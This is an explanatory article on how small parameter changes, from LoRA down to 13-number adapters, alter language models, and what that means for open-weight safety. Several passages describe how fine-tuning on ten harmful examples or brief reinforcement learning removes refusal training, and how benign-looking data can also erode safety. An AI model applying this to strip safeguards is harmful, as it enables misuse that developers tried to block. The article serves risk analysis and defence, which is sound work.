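# How few parameters it takes to change a generative model's behaviour, and what that means for open-weight safety

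## What does it mean to change a model without retraining it?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other media using patterns learned from many examples. Its behaviour comes from a fixed calculation and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from written rules. Training sets the values of these numbers, and changing them makes the same calculation give different outputs. Training all of them from scratch takes a lot of computation, but changing a finished model often takes little. Researchers have shifted what a model does by training a few thousand numbers, a few hundred, and in one experiment thirteen. This is useful to a hospital that wants a model to write notes in its own format, but it is a problem for a developer that has taught a model to decline dangerous requests and then published the weights, because others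 may be able to undo that training.

### Parameters and training

Current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up signals from the layer before and passes a result on. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The weights between one layer and the next form a grid of numbers called a matrix, and running a model consists mostly of multiplying by these matrices. The language model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and they fit in a 60.8 GiB file.

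A language model first learns by predicting text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. One round of adjustments is a training step. This stage, pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours.

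Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, learn a different task with the same machinery. A training step takes an image, mixes in random noise, and adjusts the network so that its output comes closer to that noise, as *Diffusion Models for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains. In the notation of *Generative Models* (2026), the noisy image is

z_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

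where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t runs from 1 to (usually) 1,000. Training minimises the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction of it. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network over and over, removing some of the predicted noise each time. A caption enters as an extra input to every prediction, in the formulation that *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) gives. What an image model "knows" about horses is therefore the effect that the word "horse" has on its noise predictions.

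Fine-tuning carries on with training from the finished parameters, on far fewer examples. Supervised fine-tuning supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it compactly. With θ for the original parameters, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

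summed over the examples, which means that the changed model should find the example answers as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning supplies no answers to copy. The model writes its own, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers use both methods to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and both to teach it to refuse.

Retraining would throw θ away. Fine-tuning starts from θ and looks for a useful Δθ, and an adapter goes a step further: the original weights stay fixed, and a small set of added numbers determines the whole change. (The most common adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices.)

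### What an open-weight release hands over

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines and answers requests. Bengio and colleagues distinguish open-weight models from strictly open-source ones, since most open-weight developers withhold the training code and data. The weights are still enough for most purposes. Anyone who has them can run the model offline, read every number in it, edit any of them and share the result. This lets a group without hundreds of millions of dollars adapt a model to a minority language, or keep patient records off other companies' servers.

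An open-weight release is also final. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and OpenAI could not recall. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual misusers, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. The developer can release a patched version, but nobody has to install it.

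Open models are close enough behind closed ones for this to matter. The common view in July 2026 was that the gap was three to six months, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

### Small by which measure?

A change to a model can be small in the number of parameters trained, rank, bytes, training examples, training steps or compute. A change that is small by one of these measures can be very large by another. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on ten harmful examples. They gave it 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst score, which they call the harmfulness rate, rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 50.0% after.

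| Measure | What it counts | Ten-example test on Llama-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers trained | Values that training is free to move | All of them, about 7 billion |
| Rank | Independent directions in which the change to a matrix can act | Unrestricted |
| File size | Bytes needed to store the result | A new copy of the model, about 14 GB at two bytes per number |
| Training examples | Items in the fine-tuning data | 10 |
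| Training steps | Rounds of parameter updates | 5 |
| Computing cost | Chip time or money | Five steps' worth; a ten-example run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $0.20 |

This famous demonstration removed a safeguard with little data, few training steps and little money, but it updated all of the model's parameters. It is therefore evidence about how few examples are needed, but not about how few parameters need to change.

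Rank is the least intuitive of these measures. Multiplying each entry of the column (1, 2, 3) by each entry of the row (4, 5, 6) gives a grid with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). The grid has rank one because every row is a multiple of the same row, and six numbers are enough to specify its nine entries. Adding this grid to a weight matrix can shift the output only along a single direction, whatever the input.

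At realistic sizes, the gap between how many numbers describe a change and how many entries it alters is much wider. The signal that passes between layers in gpt-oss-120b is 2,880 numbers wide, and a square matrix of that width has 8,294,400 entries. A rank-one change to such a matrix takes 5,760 numbers to write down and, if none of them is zero, alters every entry. At two bytes per number, the change fills 11.5 kilobytes. Saving the whole changed matrix instead takes 16.6 megabytes, although the model behaves identically in both cases. Changing only the diagonal entries takes 2,880 numbers, half as many as the rank-one change, and alters just one entry in 2,880, yet this change has rank 2,880, the highest possible.

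(None of these measures captures how *far* each entry moves, either. Multiply the column by a million, and the parameter count and the rank stay where they were.)

File size also depends on how precisely the file records each number. OpenAI stores most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each; at 16 bits each, the model's parameters would fill about 218 GiB. Training only a few numbers can still take a lot of compute. The software has to run the examples through the entire model to work out which way to adjust even one added number, and in reinforcement learning the model has to write its answers first.

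### Where a safeguard can sit

Some safeguards are separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks harmful. On a closed service they run on the developer's servers, where users cannot reach them. A developer can ship such a filter with open weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off without changing the model itself. Casper and colleagues call these tools trivial to disable. OpenAI warned businesses using gpt-oss that they might have to add their own protections to match those around its hosted models. A developer can also recommend placing written safety instructions ahead of the user's text, but whoever runs the model can leave them out.

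A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, and that behaviour is stored in the weights, so a user can't remove it by deleting a line of code. Someone who holds the weights has to tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal activations. Fine-tuning is one way to do that, but some forms of tampering need no training run. Refusal training leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning typically learns a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities. OpenAI's test of its own model is consistent with that finding. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used some further reinforcement learning to bring gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%, while the model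 kept its score on a hard science benchmark. Casper and colleagues also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a defence should be judged by how much work it adds for someone trying to remove it.

A model can also be safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge. Developers aim for this mainly by filtering the relevant material out of the pre-training data. Removing a safeguard does not then restore the capability, so someone who wants it has to supply the missing knowledge. However, it is unclear how much knowledge filtering removes. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found its biology scores in line with those of o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that halving. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from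 a finished model, which is harder than keeping it out during training.

### Who changes the model

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes specifying them under six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For cheap modifications, the relevant attacker has the weights, enough skill to run ordinary fine-tuning software, and a modest budget, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. An attacker without the weights still faces the developer's filters and account bans, while one who can train a comparable model has no need to remove the safeguards from someone else's.

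Wallace and colleagues also assume an attacker who cannot build a gpt-oss-level model alone. Because they wanted a worst case, they give this attacker a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, plus strong training infrastructure and expertise. That budget is comparable to the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b from scratch, which took 2.1 million chip-hours, or $4.2 million at an assumed $2 per hour, before staff, data and failed runs. A safeguard that someone can defeat with a few hundred dollars would also fail against this richer attacker, but one that withstands the smaller budget may still fail against the larger one.

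Many people also weaken safeguards without meaning to. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on a widely used set of harmless everyday instructions, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Deliberate attacks do much more damage, as ten harmful examples had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the accidental effect is still large, and it is easy to miss. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model whose refusal rate on harmful test requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after fine-tuning on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed (52.5% to 50.6%), so a clinic that tested only its medical knowledge would not have noticed that it had become less safe.

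Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose does not always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports lower safety in the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but a consistent improvement in UltraMedical, also a medical model.

The difference between accident and attack matters for judging defences, because the clinic will cooperate with a remedy, while an attacker would skip it. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into the everyday instructions, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. In the clinical case, about three seconds of arithmetic on the weights brought refusals back up to 72.0%. This repair needs care, because in a separate run the same kind of repair at full strength left the model refusing 13.5% of harmful requests and wrecked its medical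 score.

Someone inspecting the training data can't always see the intent behind it, either. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews work by He and others, who selected harmless examples that affect a model in similar ways to harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these examples degraded safety.

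## How is the smallest effective change to a model measured?

Researchers measure the smallest effective change to a model by limiting how many numbers training can set, then raising the limit until the result is nearly as good as full fine-tuning. They can't just count the weights that changed, because ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, whether or not the new behaviour required that many numbers. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) developed the method on small networks trained from scratch, in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied it to pre-trained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, and found that a few hundred numbers were sometimes enough.

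### Training along random directions

Li and colleagues begin with a toy problem that has 1,000 parameters and ten conditions. The first hundred parameters have to add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Suppose the parameters start at random values and can move only along ten fixed directions, each a random list of 1,000 numbers. Training then has to choose how far to move along each direction. Every distance affects all ten sums, so there are ten linear equations in ten unknowns, which almost always have a solution. With nine directions there would be ten equations in nine unknowns, which almost never have one. The intrinsic dimension of this problem is therefore ten. From any solution, there are 990 independent ways to move the parameters without changing the sums.

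A neural network comes with no such list of conditions, so Li and colleagues find its intrinsic dimension by experiment:

1. Take the starting weights θ₀, a list of D numbers, and freeze them.
2. Pick a small number d and draw a random grid P with D rows and d columns. Each column is one direction in which the weights can move. Freeze P too.
3. Set the model's weights to θ = θ₀ + Pv, where v is a list of d numbers that all start at zero.
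4. Train v and nothing else, then measure how well the model performs.
5. Repeat with a longer v until performance reaches 90% of what training all D numbers achieves. The smallest d that gets there is called d90.

A short v still alters the whole model, since P can spread its few entries over all D weights.

For a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits, d90 was about 750. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 20 networks of different widths and depths. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but d90 by a factor of only 1.33, so almost all the extra weights in the larger networks were redundant. On other problems, d90 was 4 for balancing a pendulum and 6,000 for playing the video game Pong from raw pixels. A network with 1.24 million weights that sorts photographs into categories was still well short of the threshold with 500,000 adjustable numbers, so a large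 network doesn't necessarily have a small intrinsic dimension.

*How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* reports that the chance of reaching a given training loss (the error that training minimises) jumps from 0 to 1 as d, the number of trainable dimensions, passes a critical value. A lower target loss raises this critical value, and good starting weights reduce it.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, strictly define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random flat d-dimensional slice through the space of weights meets the set of solutions with probability one. This is too strict for practice because, if all the solutions lie within a finite region, any slice with fewer dimensions than the full space could miss them, and the intrinsic dimension then equals the full parameter count. The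 90% threshold is more tolerant because it also accepts near-solutions. Araya and colleagues also prove bounds for simple cases. A network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units has 157,201 parameters, but by their formula its intrinsic dimension is at most 986 when it learns, from unlimited data, to imitate a network with one hidden unit. For ordinary deep nonlinear networks they have only an upper bound, since nobody has yet described all the weight settings that compute the same function, and for language models the evidence is experimental.

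### From digits to language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues' one conceptual change was to set θ₀ to the weights of a pre-trained model instead of random values. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models that people mostly fine-tune to classify text.

Storing P was the practical obstacle. RoBERTa-Large has 355 million parameters, so 1,000 directions would take 355 billion numbers, or 1.42 terabytes. The team instead used the Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already tried. It has nearly the same effect as a random grid but never stores one. It flips the signs of the entries of v at random, mixes them through a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, shuffles the results, multiplies each by a random number, and mixes again. It repeats this with fresh random values until there is one output for every weight. For a network of 60 million weights, with d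 at 1% of that, Fastfood took 0.8 seconds per pass, compared with the 73 minutes Li and colleagues estimated for a fully written-out P.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a layer-wise variant. For layer i the weights become

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ · P(v)ᵢ

where λᵢ is a trained scale, so training can change some layers a lot and others hardly at all. The scales count towards the total: with m layers, v has d − m entries.

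The two main test tasks both ask whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences from news stories, and QQP has about 363,000 training pairs of questions from the website Quora. For each model and task, the team ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000. They applied the same limit to the newly added output layer, so d covers everything that training could change.

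| d90 | MRPC, layer-wise | QQP, layer-wise | MRPC, plain | QQP, plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 | 1,861 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 | 2,493 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 | 1,000 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 | 322 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large reached 90% of its full MRPC score with 207 trained numbers, one for every 1.7 million weights. Such figures are less precise than they look. The values 774, 896, 1,037, 1,200, 1,389, 1,608 and 1,861 rise by about 16% each time, which suggests that the search moved in steps of that size.

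The larger model in each family usually needed fewer numbers, though with the plain method BERT-Large needed more than BERT-Base on MRPC. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend on MRPC across more than a dozen models. They used existing models because training a matched series was too expensive, and these differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. In the digit classifiers, which had no pre-training, size made almost no difference.

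Pre-training itself has a clearer effect. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d90 fell steadily on all six, on a plot whose axis runs from a thousand to a million. Nothing in pre-training was designed to lower d90, since the model was only learning to fill in missing words and never saw the six tasks. Easy tasks, such as telling good reviews from bad, had a lower d90 throughout than a task designed to be hard.

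### What 90% means

On MRPC, a model can reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score with only about 60% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives over a program that always answers "yes". *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, reports that RoBERTa-Large gets 90.9% of MRPC pairs right after full fine-tuning, which puts the 90% threshold at 81.8%. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the benchmark collection that includes MRPC, reports that 68% of the pairs have the same meaning, so always answering "yes" scores about 68%. Full fine-tuning adds 22.9 points to that, and the threshold requires only 13.8 of them.

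For QQP, where 63% of pairs differ in meaning and full fine-tuning reaches 92.2%, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 83.0%, which requires 68% of the possible gain. QQP is therefore held to a somewhat higher standard, which may explain some of the gap between 207 and 774. The measure fails in more lopsided tasks. If 90% of the examples share one answer, a model that always gives that answer passes the threshold, however good the fully trained model is.

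Li and colleagues reduce this problem in their game-playing tasks by shifting the rewards so that the lowest is zero, but they use raw accuracy for classifiers. This hardly affects their main example, because guessing among ten digits is right only about 10% of the time. A cleaner approach is to measure the share of the *improvement* that a small change recovers, as *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) does for some of its results on text generators.

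The measurement also depends on how accurate the model is required to be. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier, a ResNet with 280,000 weights, along random directions. It needed 1,000 to 2,000 of them to reach 90% of the accuracy of an older, weaker design, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own best accuracy, at least ten times as many for the same network and images. They had hoped to require 100%, but the result then varied widely, sometimes approaching the total number of weights, because tiny changes in accuracy decided whether a run passed. After looking at the curves, they chose 90% as a compromise between good solutions and stable measurements.

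### Why the true minimum is probably lower

A d90 of 207 means that 207 numbers are enough, but 50 numbers along better directions might also be enough, because the search only tries random directions. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their estimate crude and think the true figure is likely much lower.

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, tested how much the choice of directions matters. They fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way, saved copies during training, and used these to extract the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. Then they trained the original model along those directions only. For most tasks they used 32 directions per layer, or 384 numbers across the 12 layers of RoBERTa-Base. On MRPC this scored 87.2%, against 89.3% for full fine-tuning. The same number of random directions scored 68.4%, no better than always answering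 "yes". Averaged over eight tasks, the scores were 84.4 for the chosen directions, 85.4 for full fine-tuning and 71.1 for the random directions.

Zhang and colleagues trained the input and output layers without restriction in addition to the 384 numbers, so the total number of parameters changed was larger. But the runs with random directions also trained those layers and still failed, so the comparison is still fair. Searching along random directions can therefore miss a solution of a given size that a better-informed search finds.

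The models in all these language experiments were also classifiers. On MRPC and QQP they chose between two labels, whereas a chatbot has to produce hundreds of tokens in a sensible order. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to text generators, using Google's Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Random projections are hard to train in larger models, so they used LoRA adapters of many sizes instead and looked for the smallest that reached a fixed accuracy on school maths problems. They repeated this with different styles of solution in the training examples.

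The 4-billion model needed 2.05 million trained numbers when the examples contained ordinary worked solutions, and 1.49 million when they contained short programs for a computer to run. When the examples gave only the final answer, it needed 5.2 billion. (That is more than the model itself has, because a full-rank adapter stores two matrices for every one it changes.)

These figures are thousands of times higher than 207, but Prasad and colleagues' method could not have returned a value in the hundreds, because even the smallest LoRA they tried, at rank one, trains hundreds of thousands of numbers in a model of this size. The gap therefore doesn't show that generating text takes thousands of times more numbers than classifying it. Their results also complicate the claim that larger models need smaller changes. With ordinary worked solutions, the 4-billion model needed fewer numbers than the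 1-billion model (2.05 million against 7.34 million), but with very terse ones it needed far more (533 million against 31 million). Both comparisons are harder to interpret because the larger model had to reach a higher accuracy (63.0% against 24.3%).

None of this work measured how many numbers it takes to change a refusal.

### d90 as the length of a description

Suppose two people have copies of RoBERTa-Large, and one has trained theirs on MRPC along random directions. To share the result, that person needs to send only the 207 trained numbers, v, which take 828 bytes at four bytes each, and the seed, the single number from which a computer regenerates all the random choices in P. The recipient rebuilds P, computes θ₀ + Pv, and has the same classifier.

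Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore read d90 as the length of a description of the task, given everything already stored in the pre-trained weights. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, which says that among models that fit the data equally well, the best is the one with the shortest description. On this reading a few hundred numbers are enough because they don't have to explain English, or what it means for two sentences to agree. They only have to pick out one use of abilities that the model already has. (The 384 numbers that Zhang and colleagues trained are not a description in this sense. Nobody can regenerate their directions from a seed, and each direction is as long as the layer it belongs to.)

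Several results fit this reading. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels on their 50,000 training digits, which left no pattern to learn. A network with a d90 of about 750 on the real labels needed 190,000 numbers to memorise the random ones. Prasad and colleagues saw something similar in text generators, where replacing half of the worked solutions with wrong ones raised the requirement from 2.05 million numbers to 257 million. During pre-training, d90 falls steadily, as one would expect if the weights were absorbing more and more of what the tasks have in common.

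A short description should also mean that a model has learned a rule instead of memorising its examples, so it should do well on new ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues derive a bound of this kind:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

where m is the number of training examples and O(·) hides a constant factor. For MRPC, with d = 207 and m = 3,700, the square root is about 0.24. With all 355 million parameters in place of d it would be about 310, which is useless as a limit on an error rate that can't exceed 1. The bound covers only models trained along the random directions, however, and nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so small a space.

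The evidence for this link is decent but indirect. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that models with a lower d90 were more accurate on new examples, but they compared successive stages of a single pre-training run, and later stages would be better at most things anyway. Prasad and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the model fixed and changing only the training examples. Across 14 styles of solution, the ranking by intrinsic dimension closely matched the ranking by accuracy on test problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the smaller one (1 would be perfect agreement). The ranking held up when they varied the threshold between 70% and 90%, so relative values seem much more trustworthy than absolute ones.

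*How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* found that the critical d falls when training starts from better weights. Pre-training may therefore lower d90 just by starting the model closer to a solution, which could explain part of the evidence more simply. This explanation is compatible with the description-length reading, but it doesn't require the model to hold a compact representation of the task. A small d90 also doesn't mean that the whole model is simple. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls the relation between the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning and the effective dimension of the full pre-trained model unclear.

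d90 must also be interpreted with care because it counts numbers, while description length is measured in bits. The shuffled digits allow a rough check, since the information in random labels is known. One label out of ten carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. The 190,000 trained numbers, at 32 bits each, take up 760 kilobytes, which is more than 36 times the space needed, and they reproduce only 90% of the labels.

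## How small can a language-model adapter be?

The smallest adapter anyone has trained on a language model holds a single number. Most adapters in everyday use are LoRAs, which hold millions. Two redesigns of LoRA reduce the count this far by fixing more of the change in advance, which leaves fewer numbers to train. The best-known result with such an adapter is a score of 91% on a maths test after training 13 numbers. This result is weaker than it sounds because the score depends on how well the model did before training.

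### Two thin matrices

LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a change to add to it:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with 16.8 million entries. A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. A reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to r numbers, and B maps those to the 4,096 outputs. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but its rank is at most r. At rank 8, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries. At rank 1 they have 8,192, one for every 2,048 entries of W.

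Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins with its original behaviour. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the adjustment to each is proportional to the other. Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor.

A language model has hundreds of these matrices. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) adapt 196 of them in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, seven in each of its 28 layers. Applied to all 196, LoRA trains about 2.5 million numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32.

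The user can merge a finished adapter into the model by adding BA to W once and saving the result. The merged model is as large and as fast as the original, and anyone who still has A and B can undo the merge by subtracting BA. The user can also keep the adapter separate and compute Wx + B(Ax) for each input x. This takes slightly more computation, but it lets one copy of W serve many customers, each with their own adapter, and switching adapters means loading a few megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. A server can hold ten times as many adapters in memory if each is a tenth of the size, which is one reason Morris and colleagues give for wanting smaller ones.

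### Fewer numbers than matrices

LoRA can't go below rank 1, and even there the count grows with the width of the model. *LoRA-XS* (2024) gets rid of that dependence. It builds on an observation about ordinary LoRA, whose learned changes tend to line up with certain directions that W already contains. A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, finds these directions. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, from strongest to weakest, each of which reads the input along one direction, multiplies by a strength and writes the result along another direction. LoRA-XS takes the r strongest pieces and trains only a small grid R that recombines them:

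W' = W + U Σ R Vᵀ

V holds the r input directions, Σ the strengths and U the output directions, and all three stay fixed. The trained matrix R has r × r entries, regardless of W's width. At r = 1, each adapted matrix has one trained number, for a total of 196 in Qwen2.5-7B.

TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues introduced in February 2026, goes lower by restricting R as well:

W' = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

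Each P is a fixed grid of random numbers, and training sets only the u values of v. With u = 1, a single trained number strengthens or weakens one random mixture of a matrix's strongest directions. Many matrices can share the same v. If every matrix in the model shares it, the adapter has only u parameters in total, which can be as few as one. The count of 13 is consistent with groups of 16 matrices sharing one number each, since 196 matrices make twelve full groups and a final group of four.

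| Adapter | Trained numbers for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Trained numbers for Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (full fine-tuning) | 16,777,216 | 7.6 billion |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | about 20 million |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, rank 2 | 4 | 784 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 1 | 196 |
| TinyLoRA, groups of 16 | 1, shared with 15 others | 13 |
| TinyLoRA, all matrices sharing | 1, shared with all others | 1 |

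Morris and colleagues got the best results when they used only the two strongest directions of each matrix. Using more directions gave worse results, perhaps because a short v is then harder to train. They also found that it was better to reduce each matrix to one trainable number before sharing numbers between matrices, and to share between matrices at neighbouring depths rather than between matrices of the same type.

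Thirteen numbers at two bytes each fill 26 bytes. As with the random directions used to measure d90, the recipient has to rebuild everything else exactly, and here there is a snag. The decomposition leaves the sign of each pair of directions open, and different graphics chips pick different signs. Kulkarni and colleagues compared several chip types and found that most pairs of them disagreed on 7% to 15% of the signs. For TinyLoRA this means that the same numbers and the same seed produce a different change to the model. They solved it by saving V with every adapter, which takes far more space than the trained numbers do. (A fixed rule for choosing signs would cost nothing.)

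### The 13-number experiment

Morris and colleagues worked mainly with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems with 7,500 for training. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote four answers to each problem, and a program scored each answer 1 if the final result was right and 0 if it was wrong. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares the four scores and makes the better-than-average answers more probable and the others less so. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The supervised runs trained on example solutions instead. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and kept the best, averaged over three runs.

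Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, started at 76%. Reinforcement learning brought it to 91% with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning brought it to only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120, and worked well only with a million or more. Morris and colleagues estimate that, overall, supervised fine-tuning needs a change 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score.

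They then trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six benchmarks, up to competition level. These are the 7-billion model's scores, in per cent, for each number of trained values:

| Test | None trained | 13 | 196 | 392 | 100,352 | All 7.6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
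| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.1 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME24 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC23 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |

At face value, training 13 parameters gives two thirds of the improvement in average score that full training gives, and training 196 gives 87%. The average is a shaky measure, though, because nearly two thirds of the gain from 13 parameters comes from two small tests, AIME24 (30 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems).

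Larger models seemed to need smaller adapters. The 3-billion-parameter model in the same series recovered only 29% of its possible improvement with 16 trained parameters, and needed 252 to recover 80%. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of full fine-tuning's performance. Morris and colleagues conclude that models with trillions of parameters may be trainable for many tasks with only a handful, though this is a long extrapolation from models with a few billion.

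### Where the model started

Morris and colleagues report two GSM8K scores before training, 76% in their figures and 88.2% in their table, and label both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took the table's scores for no training and for full training from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, the base version that Alibaba had not trained to follow instructions.

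The size of the headline gain depends on the starting score. A score of 91% is 15 points above 76%, but the 91.8% in the table is only 3.6 points above 88.2%, and full training gains 3.5 points from there. The Instruct model probably starts higher still. Kulkarni and colleagues tested it without further training and got 91.7% when it always chose the most probable next token, and 90.9% when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. Training up to 16 numbers with GRPO then changed its score by at most 0.4 points. So this model scores about 91% on GSM8K without any further training.

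The six-test average has the same problem. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, the untrained Instruct model averages 51.4% when it always picks the most probable token and 48.4% when it samples tokens at random. Both are close to the 50.1% that Morris and colleagues report after training 13 parameters. The two teams used different test software, so a difference of a point or two means little. Kulkarni and colleagues also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which, if it had any effect, lowered their scores.

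The adapters in the table may have started from the plain model, with only the label wrong, in which case the before-and-after comparison is sound. The plain model does respond to tiny adapters in Kulkarni and colleagues' own runs. When it picked tokens at random, it solved 43.5% of the MATH-500 problems before training. GRPO added 6.9 points with 4 trained numbers, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with a LoRA of 81 million. So a few hundred numbers can produce more than half of a large adapter's gain, which supports the general finding, but the specific claim about 13 numbers and 91% mostly does not hold up.

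The trend with model size also needs care, because a larger model can look easier to steer just because it starts closer to the target score. If "within 95%" refers to the total score, the threshold on GSM8K is 95% of 91.7%, or 87.1%, and the 7-billion-parameter model passes that before training starts.

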